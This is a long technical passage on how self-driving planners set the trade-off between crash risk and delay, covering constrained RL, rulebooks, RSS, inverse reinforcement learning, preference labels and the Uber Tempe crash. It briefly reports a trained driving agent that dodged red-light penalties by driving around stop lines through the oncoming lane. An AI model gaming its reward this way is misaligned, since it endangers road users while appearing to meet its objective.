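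Under the official American values, a statistical life is worth about 37.7 million minutes of one person's travel time. By that measure, the slow policy would be best if every crash killed one person, the middle policy if every crash caused a severe injury (worth about 10 million minutes), and the fast policy if every crash caused a serious injury (about 4 million). The limit of 3 in 10 million fits a crash about as bad as a severe injury, whether or not the designer intended this.

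Many algorithms for constrained problems search for the price automatically. They call λ the multiplier, train the agent for a while at its current value, measure the crash rate, and then update it:

new λ = λ + η × (C − d), but never below zero

Here η is a step size. The multiplier λ rises when the agent's risk is above the limit and falls when it is below. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is a trillion, and the agent learns the best policy for each value of λ. It first learns the fast policy, which exceeds the limit by 7 in 10 million, so λ rises by 700,000 minutes a round. After six rounds λ is 4.2 million and the fast policy is still best. After the seventh λ is 4.9 million, and the agent switches to the middle policy. That policy's risk equals the limit, so λ stops changing.

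The multiplier adjusts when the other rewards change, unlike a hand-set collision penalty. If the designer doubles the reward for progress, the multiplier rises until the agent meets the limit again.

The limit may also fall between the risks of two policies. With a limit of 5 in 10 million, λ moves back and forth around 4.3 million and the agent alternates between the middle and fast policies. A fleet that used the fast policy on two trips out of seven would meet the limit exactly, with an average trip of 24.1 minutes. But the passengers on those two trips would face twice the allowed risk. A designer who wants the limit to apply to every trip has to forbid such mixtures.

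Without mixtures, a limit can lead to a policy that no price would. If the middle policy took 29 minutes, it would beat the slow one only at prices below 5 million minutes and the fast one only at prices above 10 million. No price meets both conditions, but a limit of 3 in 10 million would still lead to the middle policy.

A limit doesn't make rare crashes easier to measure. If the algorithm updates the multiplier λ after every 100,000 simulated trips, most batches will contain no crashes, and λ will fall after each of those batches even if the agent is breaking the limit.

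### Limiting the risk of each action

One way to avoid this is to calculate the risk from a traffic model instead of counting crashes. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) does this for a simulated left turn at a junction without traffic lights, where the car may meet another car and a pedestrian.

They first divided the junction into a grid of positions and speeds. Working backwards from the end of the turn, they calculated the highest possible probability of finishing without a collision after each action in each situation. During training and afterwards, the agent could choose only actions for which this probability was above 0.9999. If no action qualified, it fell back on the safest one. (With both a car and a pedestrian present, the team calculated the two risks separately, allowed only actions that passed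 both tests, and had the car brake hard if none did.)

The team compared this agent with one that learned from a collision penalty alone, and with two simpler drivers. Each drove 10,000 simulated turns per scenario. With both a car and a pedestrian, the results were:

| Driver | Turns with a collision | Average time steps per turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Learned from a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22.2 |
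| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00% | 87.3 |
| Learned among allowed actions | 0.00% | 28.5 |

The limit slowed the learned driver by 6.3 time steps per turn and prevented about one collision in every 100 turns. Almost anyone would accept a delay of roughly 660 time steps to avoid a collision. With only a pedestrian present, the learned driver was both safer and faster with the limit than without it.

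Bouton and colleagues also plotted collisions against crossing time for a range of reward values. The agent with the limit reached combinations that the agent without it never reached under any of the rewards they tried. When they set the collision penalty to 5 points and the reward for completing the turn to 1 point, the agent without the limit stayed where it was. But an agent that crashes on 1 percent of turns would average about 0.94 points per turn, before any time penalty, while staying put earns nothing. The refusal to drive therefore looks like a failure to learn, and a better-trained agent might have closed some of the gap. The agent with the limit also benefited from a model of the other road users, which the team had already used to work out which actions were safe.

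The threshold of 0.9999 is a value judgement too. It allows one collision per 10,000 turns, or about one every 2.7 years for someone who makes ten such turns a day. The earlier target of one collision in 25 million crossings is 2,500 times stricter.

The true risk can also exceed the threshold. The probability for each action assumes that the car drives as safely as possible afterwards, but at the next step the agent may again take almost the full permitted risk. Over 28 steps, the total could in principle reach 28 in 10,000, or about 1 in 360. The risk seen in the simulations was lower, but even 10,000 turns without a collision are consistent with a true risk of up to about 3 in 10,000. All of these figures depend on the model, which assumes that the other car's route is known and that pedestrians walk at around 1 metre per second.

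### Ranking the rules

A strict priority order avoids the single total that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* objected to. The car compares two drives on the most important rule and looks at the next rule only if the drives tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of this kind at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule gives a drive a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. For example, the score for speeding can be the time spent above the limit. The score for hurting people can be the kinetic energy that reaches their bodies, so braking lowers the score even when the car can no longer avoid hitting someone.

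A rulebook is a set of such rules and a ranking of them, though some pairs of rules may be unranked. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x breaks less badly.

The team tested two rankings on a car passing a stationary vehicle. When the clearance rule ranked above the lane-keeping rule, the car crossed the lane line to leave more room. When the ranking was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed closer. The designer didn't have to decide how many centimetres of clearance a second in the wrong lane is worth.

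In another test, the ranking determines which vehicle the car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It can't stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake and makes the impact gentler. If avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is on the wrong side of the road. The car then crashes harder to avoid being at fault, and it would do so however much harder the crash was.

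### Any delay for any gain in safety

The same feature causes trouble when safety ranks above time. Of the three policies with trips of 30, 25 and 22 minutes, an agent that ranks crash risk strictly first would choose the slowest. It would choose a ten-hour trip over that one if doing so lowered the crash risk from 1 in 10 million to 0.99 in 10 million, and it would stay parked if it could. Travel time would matter only when two policies had exactly the same crash risk, which almost never happens.

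Strict priority works much better for some comparisons than for others. When the outcomes are certain, it reproduces the German rule that puts injury to people above damage to property. But if it also applies to probabilities of injury, the car would have to wreck an empty truck to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of bruising someone.

nuTonomy's rules score a complete outcome, meaning the path of every vehicle and person in the scene, rather than a probability. If a planner predicts no collision on either of two paths, both score zero on the collision rule and lower-priority rules decide between them, even if one path is slightly riskier. The car can set off only because the prediction treats small risks as zero. How small a risk must be to count as zero depends on the planner, and perhaps nobody chose that threshold deliberately.

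A designer can set the number openly with a threshold, for example by scoring any crash risk up to 3 in 10 million as full compliance. The slow and middle policies then tie on safety, and the car picks the middle one because it is faster. The limit leads to the same choice, so the threshold implies the same range of prices. The threshold is also awkward in the same way as the limit, because reducing risk has no value below it and outweighs any delay above it. The car would triple its risk from 1 to 3 in 10 million to save one second, but it would not accept an increase from 3 to 3.1 in 10 million to save an hour.

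Treating nearly equal risks as ties can make the ranking go in circles, although it looks more flexible. Suppose risks that differ by less than 2.5 in 10 million count as equal, and a new policy takes 24 minutes with a risk of 5 in 10 million. The middle policy beats the slow one on time, and the new policy beats the middle one on time. But the slow policy beats the new one on safety, because their risks differ by 4 in 10 million, so no policy is best. Censi and colleagues avoid such circles because each of their rules gives a drive the same score whatever it is compared with.

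Thresholds also affect the lower rules. The clearance rule, for instance, applies only when the car comes within a set distance of an obstacle. If staying in lane leaves 60 centimetres and the threshold is 1 metre, the car has to break either the lane rule or the clearance rule, and their ranking decides which. With a threshold of 50 centimetres, it can obey both, and the ranking no longer matters. The team suggests learning this distance from data about local driving.

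Developers still need weights when two rules have the same rank. In a third test, the car has to change lanes before a junction. The planner adds two penalties, one for changing lanes too late and one for turning sharply, with the second multiplied by a constant, and changing that constant changes the path. The nuTonomy software had about 15 rules, and the team estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups. Developers would still have to rank or weigh many of the roughly 17 rules in each group.

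Some rules are also hard to turn into a score. Sisask and colleagues want their cars to yield at certain lines on the road, but they have not yet found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded. In 63 test encounters with their trained policy, the car on the main road yielded to the car on the side road 59 percent of the time, even though the side-road car should have yielded. Hiding the lines from the cars changed which one yielded in only one encounter.

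### Fixed rules around a learned driver

A designer can also leave safety out of the learning and enforce it separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed this in 2016 because very large penalties make learning noisy. They split the driving system into a part that learns what to try to do and a part that works out how to do it safely.

The learned part outputs "Desires", which are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle that tells the car to give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep its distance. A planner that doesn't learn then looks for the best path over the next second. Each Desire adds a penalty to paths that depart from it. If the car should give way, for example, a path is penalized unless the car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle. If it would arrive only 0.2 seconds later, the penalty is the 0.3-second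 shortfall times a weight.

The planner also has hard constraints. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. However aggressive the learned part's Desires are, the planner follows them only as far as these constraints allow.

They demonstrated this with proprietary software on a stretch of road where traffic from both sides has to cross over within about 100 metres, and they advise against treating the demonstration as a reproducible experiment. The constraints also depend on accurate predictions. If the planner predicts that another car will keep going but it brakes instead, a path can satisfy every constraint and still end in a collision.

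The same three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, then proposed a set of rules that doesn't need such predictions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that the rules turn the goal of safety into conditions engineers can check, with the aim of proving mathematically that a car following them avoids collisions.

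The best-known rule sets a minimum distance to the vehicle in front, much like the safe gap in the near-miss penalty:

safe gap = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² ÷ (2b) − u² ÷ (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. In the worst case, the car in front brakes at B, while the car behind accelerates at a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at only b. (If the result is negative, no gap is needed.)

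*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that cars obeying the RSS rules do not collide along the direction of the road. The proof holds for the values in the formula, but someone has to choose them. The table shows the safe gap for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with an acceleration of 2 m/s² during the reaction time. The last column shows how many 5-metre cars one lane could carry per hour if every car kept that gap.

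| Reaction time | Braking of the car behind | Hardest braking in front | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 78 m | 1,080 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m | 1,420 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m | 2,570 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 17 m | 4,090 |

Every row describes a car that obeys the same rule. If a designer chooses the last row and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², then in the worst case the rule allows for, the car behind hits it with a speed difference of about 34 km/h. The theorem is still true, because it assumes that the car in front brakes less hard than this. Assuming harder braking makes such crashes rarer but slows traffic, so the designer is still trading accidents against time.

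*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the guarantee of zero accidents also requires all cars to follow the rules. It adds that RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and that what counts as aggressive depends on the society.

### Rules first, learning second

In a 2026 planner by Distelzweig and colleagues, fixed rules do most of the driving and a learned policy takes over when they fail, the reverse of the 2016 arrangement. It builds on a rule-based planner that proposes 15 paths at different speeds and scores each for traffic rules, progress and comfort. The rule-based planner can't change lanes, so it often gets stuck behind an obstacle. If every path scores zero because it would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, a policy trained by self-play suggests several actions. The planner projects each action one second ahead, scores the results and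 takes the best.

All the scores in the table are out of 100. The mixed traffic consists of the team's aggressive, normal and cautious drivers.

| Planner | Avoiding collisions, nuPlan | Overall, nuPlan | Overall, difficult scenes with mixed traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules only | 97.9 | 92.1 | 24.6 |
| Learned policy only | 91.5 | 67.2 | 51.5 |
| Rules first, then learned policy | 98.4 | 92.5 | 56.7 |

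On nuPlan, the combination is barely better than the rules alone, because the rules rarely fail in ordinary traffic. In the difficult scenes, it scores more than twice as high as the rules and somewhat higher than the learned policy. However, the learned policy takes over when the rules find no acceptable path, and the only check on it then covers just the next second and assumes that everyone else keeps the same speed.

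### Setting the trade-off after training

A designer who can't decide before training how heavily to penalize crashes can give the agent the reward weights as an input, as in Gigaflow. After training, the designer can run the agent with many different weights, plot crashes against travel time, and choose a point on the curve. To meet a crash limit, the designer can pick the weights that give the shortest travel time while keeping crashes below the limit, without training again.

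Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report long distances between incidents for Gigaflow. These results come from the setting that put safety first for every car, so they don't show what happens at other settings or in traffic with other priorities.

Sisask and colleagues tested such a setting in their own version, where collision weights range from 0 to 1. Pairs in which both cars had a weight below 0.1 made up 1 percent of all pairs but 8 percent of collisions. At least one car had a weight below 0.1 in 49 percent of collisions, but in only about 19 percent of all pairs. If one car had a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference, so a high weight gives a car limited protection against one with a low weight.

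Cars left the road more often when the weight for hitting the edge of the road was below 0.25. Above that, the weight made no visible difference, so a designer who raised it from 0.3 to 1 would get no extra safety. The agent never trained with weights above 1, so nobody can count on a setting of 10 to make it more careful.

No setting can correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. In its tests, the team set every penalty weight to the maximum, including the one for red lights. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the team watched, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane.

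Distelzweig and colleagues found that the "aggressive" setting of their policy reached its goals most often and the "cautious" setting least often, as intended. But the cautious setting was not the safest, so a designer needs to check the results at each setting rather than rely on its name. They also observe that the method shifts the design work to choosing the range of weights for training.

Passengers could also change the setting during a trip. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, the 2026 system with fast, comfort and stop modes, does this by switching between two separately trained policies rather than feeding weights into one. The team behind it tested each policy in 25 simulated runs along a single-lane city route of about 1.5 kilometres:

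| Measure | Fast | Comfort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed | 4.51 m/s | 4.40 m/s |
| Average time gap to the vehicle in front | 3.0 s | 6.4 s |
| Runs with a collision | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The comfort policy took only about 10 seconds longer and more than doubled the gap. Traffic lights and other vehicles slowed both policies, so driving more aggressively saved little time. The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety, since a car with a 10 percent chance of crashing on each run would still complete 25 runs without a collision about 7 percent of the time.

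The collision penalty is 50 points in both modes, but it carries less weight in fast mode. At the speed limit, the fast policy earns 3 points a second for its speed and the comfort policy earns 1.5. Counting only this reward, a collision cancels about 17 seconds of driving in fast mode and 33 seconds in comfort mode. A passenger who asks the car to hurry therefore halves the penalty for hitting someone relative to the speed reward, even if that person is a pedestrian who had no say in the request.

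## Inferring the values from people

Prices, limits and adjustable settings all depend on a number that somebody chooses. A designer can instead try to infer the number from evidence about what people want. This evidence can be how people drive, which of two drives they prefer, or a reward that a designer has already written for familiar situations. Each method needs a model of how people's values lead to their choices, and errors in the model cause errors in the inferred values.

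### How people drive

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make recorded driving the best choice, or nearly so. Abbeel and Ng used the idea in 2004, and *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes how it learned different driving styles on a simulated highway.

Real drivers are not perfectly consistent. The most common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, therefore assumes only that people choose drives with higher returns more often:

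P(drive) = exp(return of that drive) ÷ the sum of exp(return) over all possible drives

If only two drives are possible, with returns of −8 and −10, the person picks the better one 88 percent of the time. The algorithm adjusts the reward weights to make the recorded drives as probable as possible.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) applies this to pairs of people travelling side by side in small one-person vehicles. At each moment, the team listed paths the driver could have taken over the next 3 seconds and treated the one closest to the actual path as the driver's choice. They fitted the weights ten times, leaving out a different pair each time. The left-out drivers' real choices ranked at 0.898 on average, where 1 is the top rank and 0.5 is chance. Picking a path at random gives the driver's real choice a typical probability of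 0.8 percent. Equal weights raise that to 2.3 percent and fitted weights to 3.5 percent, which means much of the improvement came from choosing sensible attributes.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps researchers used this method to infer route preferences from 110 million trips, improving route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Travellers choose routes often and soon find out how long each one takes, but they get no such feedback about a one-in-a-million crash risk.

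*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the identification problem, which is that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour, even with perfect records. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all driving equally good, so it fits any recording. Economists who infer preferences from choices have the same problem, and Rawat and Rust note that both fields solve it by adding assumptions. For accidents, the most important assumption concerns what the driver believes about risk.

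### What a following distance reveals

Suppose that a driver follows another car all the way to work, h seconds behind it. A longer gap means arriving slightly later, but it also makes a crash less likely. Say the driver believes that the crash risk for the trip is k ÷ h, so that doubling the gap halves the risk. If the driver considers a crash as bad as V seconds of delay, the total cost of the gap is

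h + V × k ÷ h

The cost is lowest when 1 − V × k ÷ h² = 0, which gives

V = h² ÷ k

A camera shows that the driver keeps a gap of 2 seconds. The value of a crash then depends on k, which no camera can record:

| The driver's believed crash risk at 2 seconds | k | Inferred value of a crash | In dollars, at $21.80 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 in 10 million | 4 in 10 million | 10 million seconds | $61,000 |
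| 2 in 100 million | 4 in 100 million | 100 million seconds | $606,000 |

Both drivers keep the same gap because only the product V × k affects it. More hours of recordings would not help to tell them apart. If an analyst assumes the belief in the first row and the driver actually holds the one in the second, the inferred accident value is ten times too low. An overconfident driver causes an error in this direction. (The two errors match exactly here because the belief is wrong by the same factor at every gap. If it were wrong by different factors, the relevant error would be in how much risk the driver thinks a slightly longer gap removes.)

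A car trained with the wrong value could still look right on the same road. With k at 4 in 10 million and V at 10 million seconds, it also stays 2 seconds behind the car ahead. The mistake appears in situations where the driver judges risk more accurately. Suppose the driver knows the risk of left turns well. To save 8 seconds, the driver would accept a crash risk of up to 8 in 100 million, but the car would accept ten times that risk, or 8 in 10 million.

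The wage studies behind the official value of a life have a similar weakness, because workers may misjudge how dangerous a job is. An analyst could ask drivers what risk they think they are taking, but few people can answer reliably about risks this small.

### Why recordings with few crashes leave the value open

In *SafeAlign-VLA*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out that most open driving datasets consist of good driving and contain few failures. Even difficult situations are rare. For *WOD-E2E*, Waymo researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual events such as animals on the road or vehicles cutting in. Their automatic search kept 0.1 percent of the miles, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03 percent.

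A recording without crashes mostly shows that the penalty for an accident is not very small. Suppose a driver can either brake or hit something at each of 1,000 moments and brakes every time, and that a crash is W points worse than braking. The maximum-entropy model gives this record a probability of 95.6 percent if W is 10 and 99.9998 percent if W is 20. The fit keeps improving as W grows, but so slightly that 20 points and 20 million fit the recording almost equally well. Many algorithms include a term that discourages large weights, and in this example that term would determine the accident penalty.

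Adding a few crashes to the data would not solve the problem, because drivers rarely choose to crash. They choose a gap or a speed that carries some risk, so the analyst again needs to know how risky they thought it was. Most recorded choices are also easy, so drivers with very different accident values act the same way, as they would at the earlier junction where every gap was either very safe or very dangerous.

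### Which of two drives people prefer

People can reject a drive that they would never produce themselves, so comparisons can cover crashes without anyone having to crash. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) sets out the usual model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. A person sees drives A and B and says which is better. The model assumes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(return of B − return of A))

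This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two drives to choose from. Training adjusts the reward function to make people's answers as probable as possible. The comparisons can also come from rankings. Muslimani and colleagues obtained 1,429 different comparisons from 56 simulated racing time trials.

The formula uses agreement between people to measure how much better one drive is than another, which can badly distort the value of an accident. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a trip that is one minute shorter, perhaps because the others hardly notice the difference. Saving a minute is then worth ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41 points. Suppose also that 999 out of 1,000 people prefer a safe trip to an equally long one with a crash, and the other person clicks the wrong button. Avoiding the crash is then worth ln(999), or 6.9 points. By this measure, a crash is only as bad as a 17-minute delay,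 which costs about $6.

Asking people to compare gambles is better in principle, because the designer states the risk and doesn't have to guess what drivers believe it is. If people split evenly between arriving a minute late and arriving on time with a 1-in-1-million risk of a crash, their choices imply that a crash is about a million times as bad as arriving a minute late. But few people can judge such a small risk.

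### Who or what supplies the preferences

Recent driving research uses "preference" to mean very different things. Xu and colleagues asked experts to rate three possible 5-second paths from 0 to 10 in each difficult situation. They wanted human ratings because fixed rules can misjudge such situations, for example by penalising a car that leaves the road to avoid an emergency. A planner's score depends on how closely its path matches the highly rated ones. Two of the ten best published planners listed in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) scored 7.84 and 7.856 on the hidden test.

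Such ratings are useful for ranking planners but unsuitable as payoffs, because an agent that maximised the average rating would accept a large crash risk for a slightly better path. The rule-based scores of Li and colleagues have the same problem.

*DriveCritic* (2025) collected pairs of paths where rule-based scores and human judgement are likely to differ, such as when a human driver makes slow progress for a good reason. Its labels come from an annotator with more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests driving scores on 862 of these pairs, and says that GPT-4 labelled them and people verified the labels. The team also removed pairs without a clear preference, although people's values are most likely to differ on close calls.

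Other work labels drives automatically instead of asking people to judge them. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts paths into groups using two cut-offs on a rule-based score. *DriveReward* (2026) labels paths with a simulator, fixed rules and a large language model. A planner trained on these labels learns the values of whoever wrote the rules, plus any biases of the language model. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that preference training depends critically on how well the comparisons reflect real human preferences.

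Tian and colleagues also use a rule. They label a recorded drive as negative if the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, then generate a safer alternative and train the planner to move towards it. Their planner scored 89.1 out of 100 on a standard benchmark, compared with 87.8 for ordinary training on recorded driving. In simulated accident scenes, it collided in 3.36 percent of cases, compared with 5.13 percent for the next-best model. The benchmark result is partly circular because they used the same scoring formula to select the safer alternatives, calculate part of the reward, and evaluate the finished planner. The accident scenes are better evidence that examples of danger help, but they don't measure how much delay people would accept to avoid a crash.

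Human reactions during a drive are a more direct source. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats the car's planned path as undesirable if a human driver takes over within the next 6 seconds. People tend to take over at moments that worry them, but their decisions also depend on what they expect the car to do. A nervous driver may interrupt a safe manoeuvre, and an inattentive one may let a dangerous manoeuvre continue.

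*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) infers a passenger's weights from an emotion score and assumes that the passenger prefers whichever trip has the higher average score. So far the passengers are simulated. A real passenger looking at a phone during a near miss might give that trip a high score.

### The reward a designer wrote

A reward function that a designer has already written is also evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the designer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. The function may be wrong in other situations.

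Let u be the weights the designer wrote, w the weights that describe what they really want, and M the situations they considered. The agent works out how it would drive in M under u. Let φ(u) be the average attributes of those drives, such as minutes of delay. The model of the designer is

P(u | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(u))

Here w·φ(u) is the true value of the driving that u produces, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A high β means that the designer seldom makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w, called the posterior:

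P(w | u, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(u)) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ(v)) over every reward v the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) prevents the agent from favouring weights that give every drive a high score.

Suppose that a designer tested a car only on dry roads, and the reward deducts 1 point per second. Driving fast on a wet road might not matter, or it might deserve a further penalty of 5 points per second. Dry roads can't distinguish the two, so the posterior is the same as the initial belief, say 95 percent for no penalty and 5 percent for the penalty. The car now reaches a wet stretch that takes 20 seconds at full speed or 30 seconds at a slower speed:

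- Driving fast scores −20 without the penalty and −120 with it, or −25 on average.
- Driving slowly scores −30 in both cases.

A car that maximises its average score over the plausible values of w drives fast. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent choose the drive with the highest worst-case score across those values. This makes the car slow down on wet roads, although nobody specified that they are dangerous.

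They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map also had 5 percent lava, which the designer had forgotten. An agent that took the written reward literally often walked into the lava, while the cautious agent avoided it much more reliably. Both agents did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal agent. The cautious agent found it harder to infer the designer's wishes because it had to use behaviour planned on these labels instead of the raw observations.

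Such an agent also avoids new things that are harmless or good, so a car might stop for a drifting plastic bag. The problem is worse when the uncertainty is about the collision penalty itself. If the designer's tests never required a choice between delay and crash risk, very large penalties remain plausible, and a car that plans for the worst may not set off at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer further questions in such cases.

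### Designing for one situation at a time

Changing a reward weight to fix behavior in one situation often makes it worse in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each situation. The method multiplied the probabilities from these rewards to get a single posterior over the weights, and the robot planned with the average weights under that posterior.

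Thirty people tried both methods on five grid maps, and 60 tried them on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4 percent less time. In new situations, it also reduced regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8 percent.

Separate design had a smaller advantage in follow-up studies over a wider range of maps, taking 25.7 percent less time and producing 43.6 percent less regret. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. When every map contained all five, the two methods performed about equally, because the designer had to weigh all five at once with either method.

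The participants did not have to decide what they wanted, because the team showed them the path the robot should take. The results therefore show that people can express a given goal more easily in pieces, but not that they know how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the algorithm also chooses the next situation, looking for the one where the designer's answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the true weights. If a crash might be as bad as either 10 million or 100 million seconds of waiting, for example, it could present a choice between waiting 8 seconds and taking a gap with a 1 in 4 million risk of a crash. The lower value favours going and the higher one favours waiting, so the designer's answer would indicate which value is right.

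In a test of the method, a simulated car had to merge into the leftmost lane past traffic cones and other cars. The reward had six weighted attributes: speed, control effort, lane position, and closeness to cars, obstacles and the road edge. With simulated designers, the method found better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing those with the most nearby cars and cones. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where two other cars were enough to make the car crash.

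The team then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds. Rewards designed with the method's situations led to the fewest failures on seven tests, which covered faults such as colliding, leaving the road and stopping. The experts also rated as bad some drives that passed every test, including three near-collisions. A search that looked only for test failures would have missed these cases. However, the other cars all drove at constant speed, and the experts saw one drive at a time, which doesn't help a designer tell a 1-in-4-million risk from a 1-in-40-million risk.

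### When the model of people is wrong

All these methods assume that people choose sensibly apart from some random error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examined how much harm a wrong assumption can do. They first proved that, for continuous actions such as steering, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still lead the algorithm to a badly wrong reward. The proof uses a contrived example in which the person deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

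Their second theorem is more hopeful. Under some conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

D measures how far the person's real choices differ from the model's predictions, and c measures how strongly choices respond to the reward weights. A better model of people then guarantees a smaller limit on the error. If the person has false beliefs about what actions lead to, D is at most

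2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the beliefs) ÷ (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor.

These limits give little reassurance about accident values. With two actions, a largest reward of 1,000, a discount factor of 0.99 and a belief error of one in a million, D can be as high as 40, which rules out almost nothing. In most everyday situations, the accident value has no visible effect on what a driver does, so c is close to zero and the limit on the error becomes very large. Hong and colleagues also assume that the recordings point to a single best reward, but this assumption fails in the following-distance example.

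Their experiments support the hopeful theorem for a simpler kind of value. Ten people flew the simulated Lunar Lander, often crashing because they misjudged gravity, and the algorithm tried to infer where they wanted to land. Its error shrank as the team moved from assuming a near-perfect pilot to modeling how these people actually flew. The intended landing site affects almost every movement of the controls, so it is much easier to infer than the value people place on a rare accident.

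### Whose driving, and how to check the result

Hong and colleagues note that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. Pooling driving recordings makes this choice without anyone noticing, because it gives more weight to people who drive more. A person who drives 40,000 km a year supplies four times as much data as one who drives 10,000 km, and a pedestrian who never drives supplies none. Drivers' choices also show the risks they impose on pedestrians but don't show which risks pedestrians would accept.

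Human driving may be the wrong standard. Tian and colleagues applied their 2-second rule to about 103,000 training samples of recorded driving and marked about 35,000 as negative. Either people often drive with too little margin or the rule is too strict, and the recordings alone don't show which.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes between copying behaviour and finding out what people want, which can lead to different driving. In the following-distance model, the best gap is the square root of V × k. If a car reacts so fast that its crash risk at every gap is a quarter of the human driver's, the same accident value leads it to follow at 1 second, while a car that copied the driver would follow at 2. The designer can't determine from the inferred value whether to use the extra skill to save time or to prevent crashes.

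A designer can test a learned reward in the same way as a hand-written one, for example by comparing its scores for a parked car and a car that crashes. A neural network reward has no separate collision penalty to read off, so the designer has to run it on complete drives that include crashes. Its training data probably included few such drives, so its scores for them may be close to arbitrary.

Weights that predict people's choices well may still need correcting. The weights for the side-by-side vehicles ranked the choices of unfamiliar drivers well, but the team changed several of the values before using the planner. The fitting method evaluated each moment separately, so it couldn't detect problems that build up over a whole run, such as two vehicles repeatedly swapping sides or one spinning on the spot.

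## Who chooses the values for cars on the road

Companies choose the values for the cars they put on public roads and rarely publish them. Most of what outsiders know comes from accident investigations and recalls. In the two best-documented cases, engineers had written the trade-off between safety and delay into the software as fixed rules. Someone had still decided how much risk to accept, even though there was no learned reward to inspect.

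### Uber's one-second delay before braking

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A 2019 report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the car's rule for emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the human operator took over first. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake violently for no reason.

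After that second, the car braked as hard as the two limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even when braking harder could have softened the impact.

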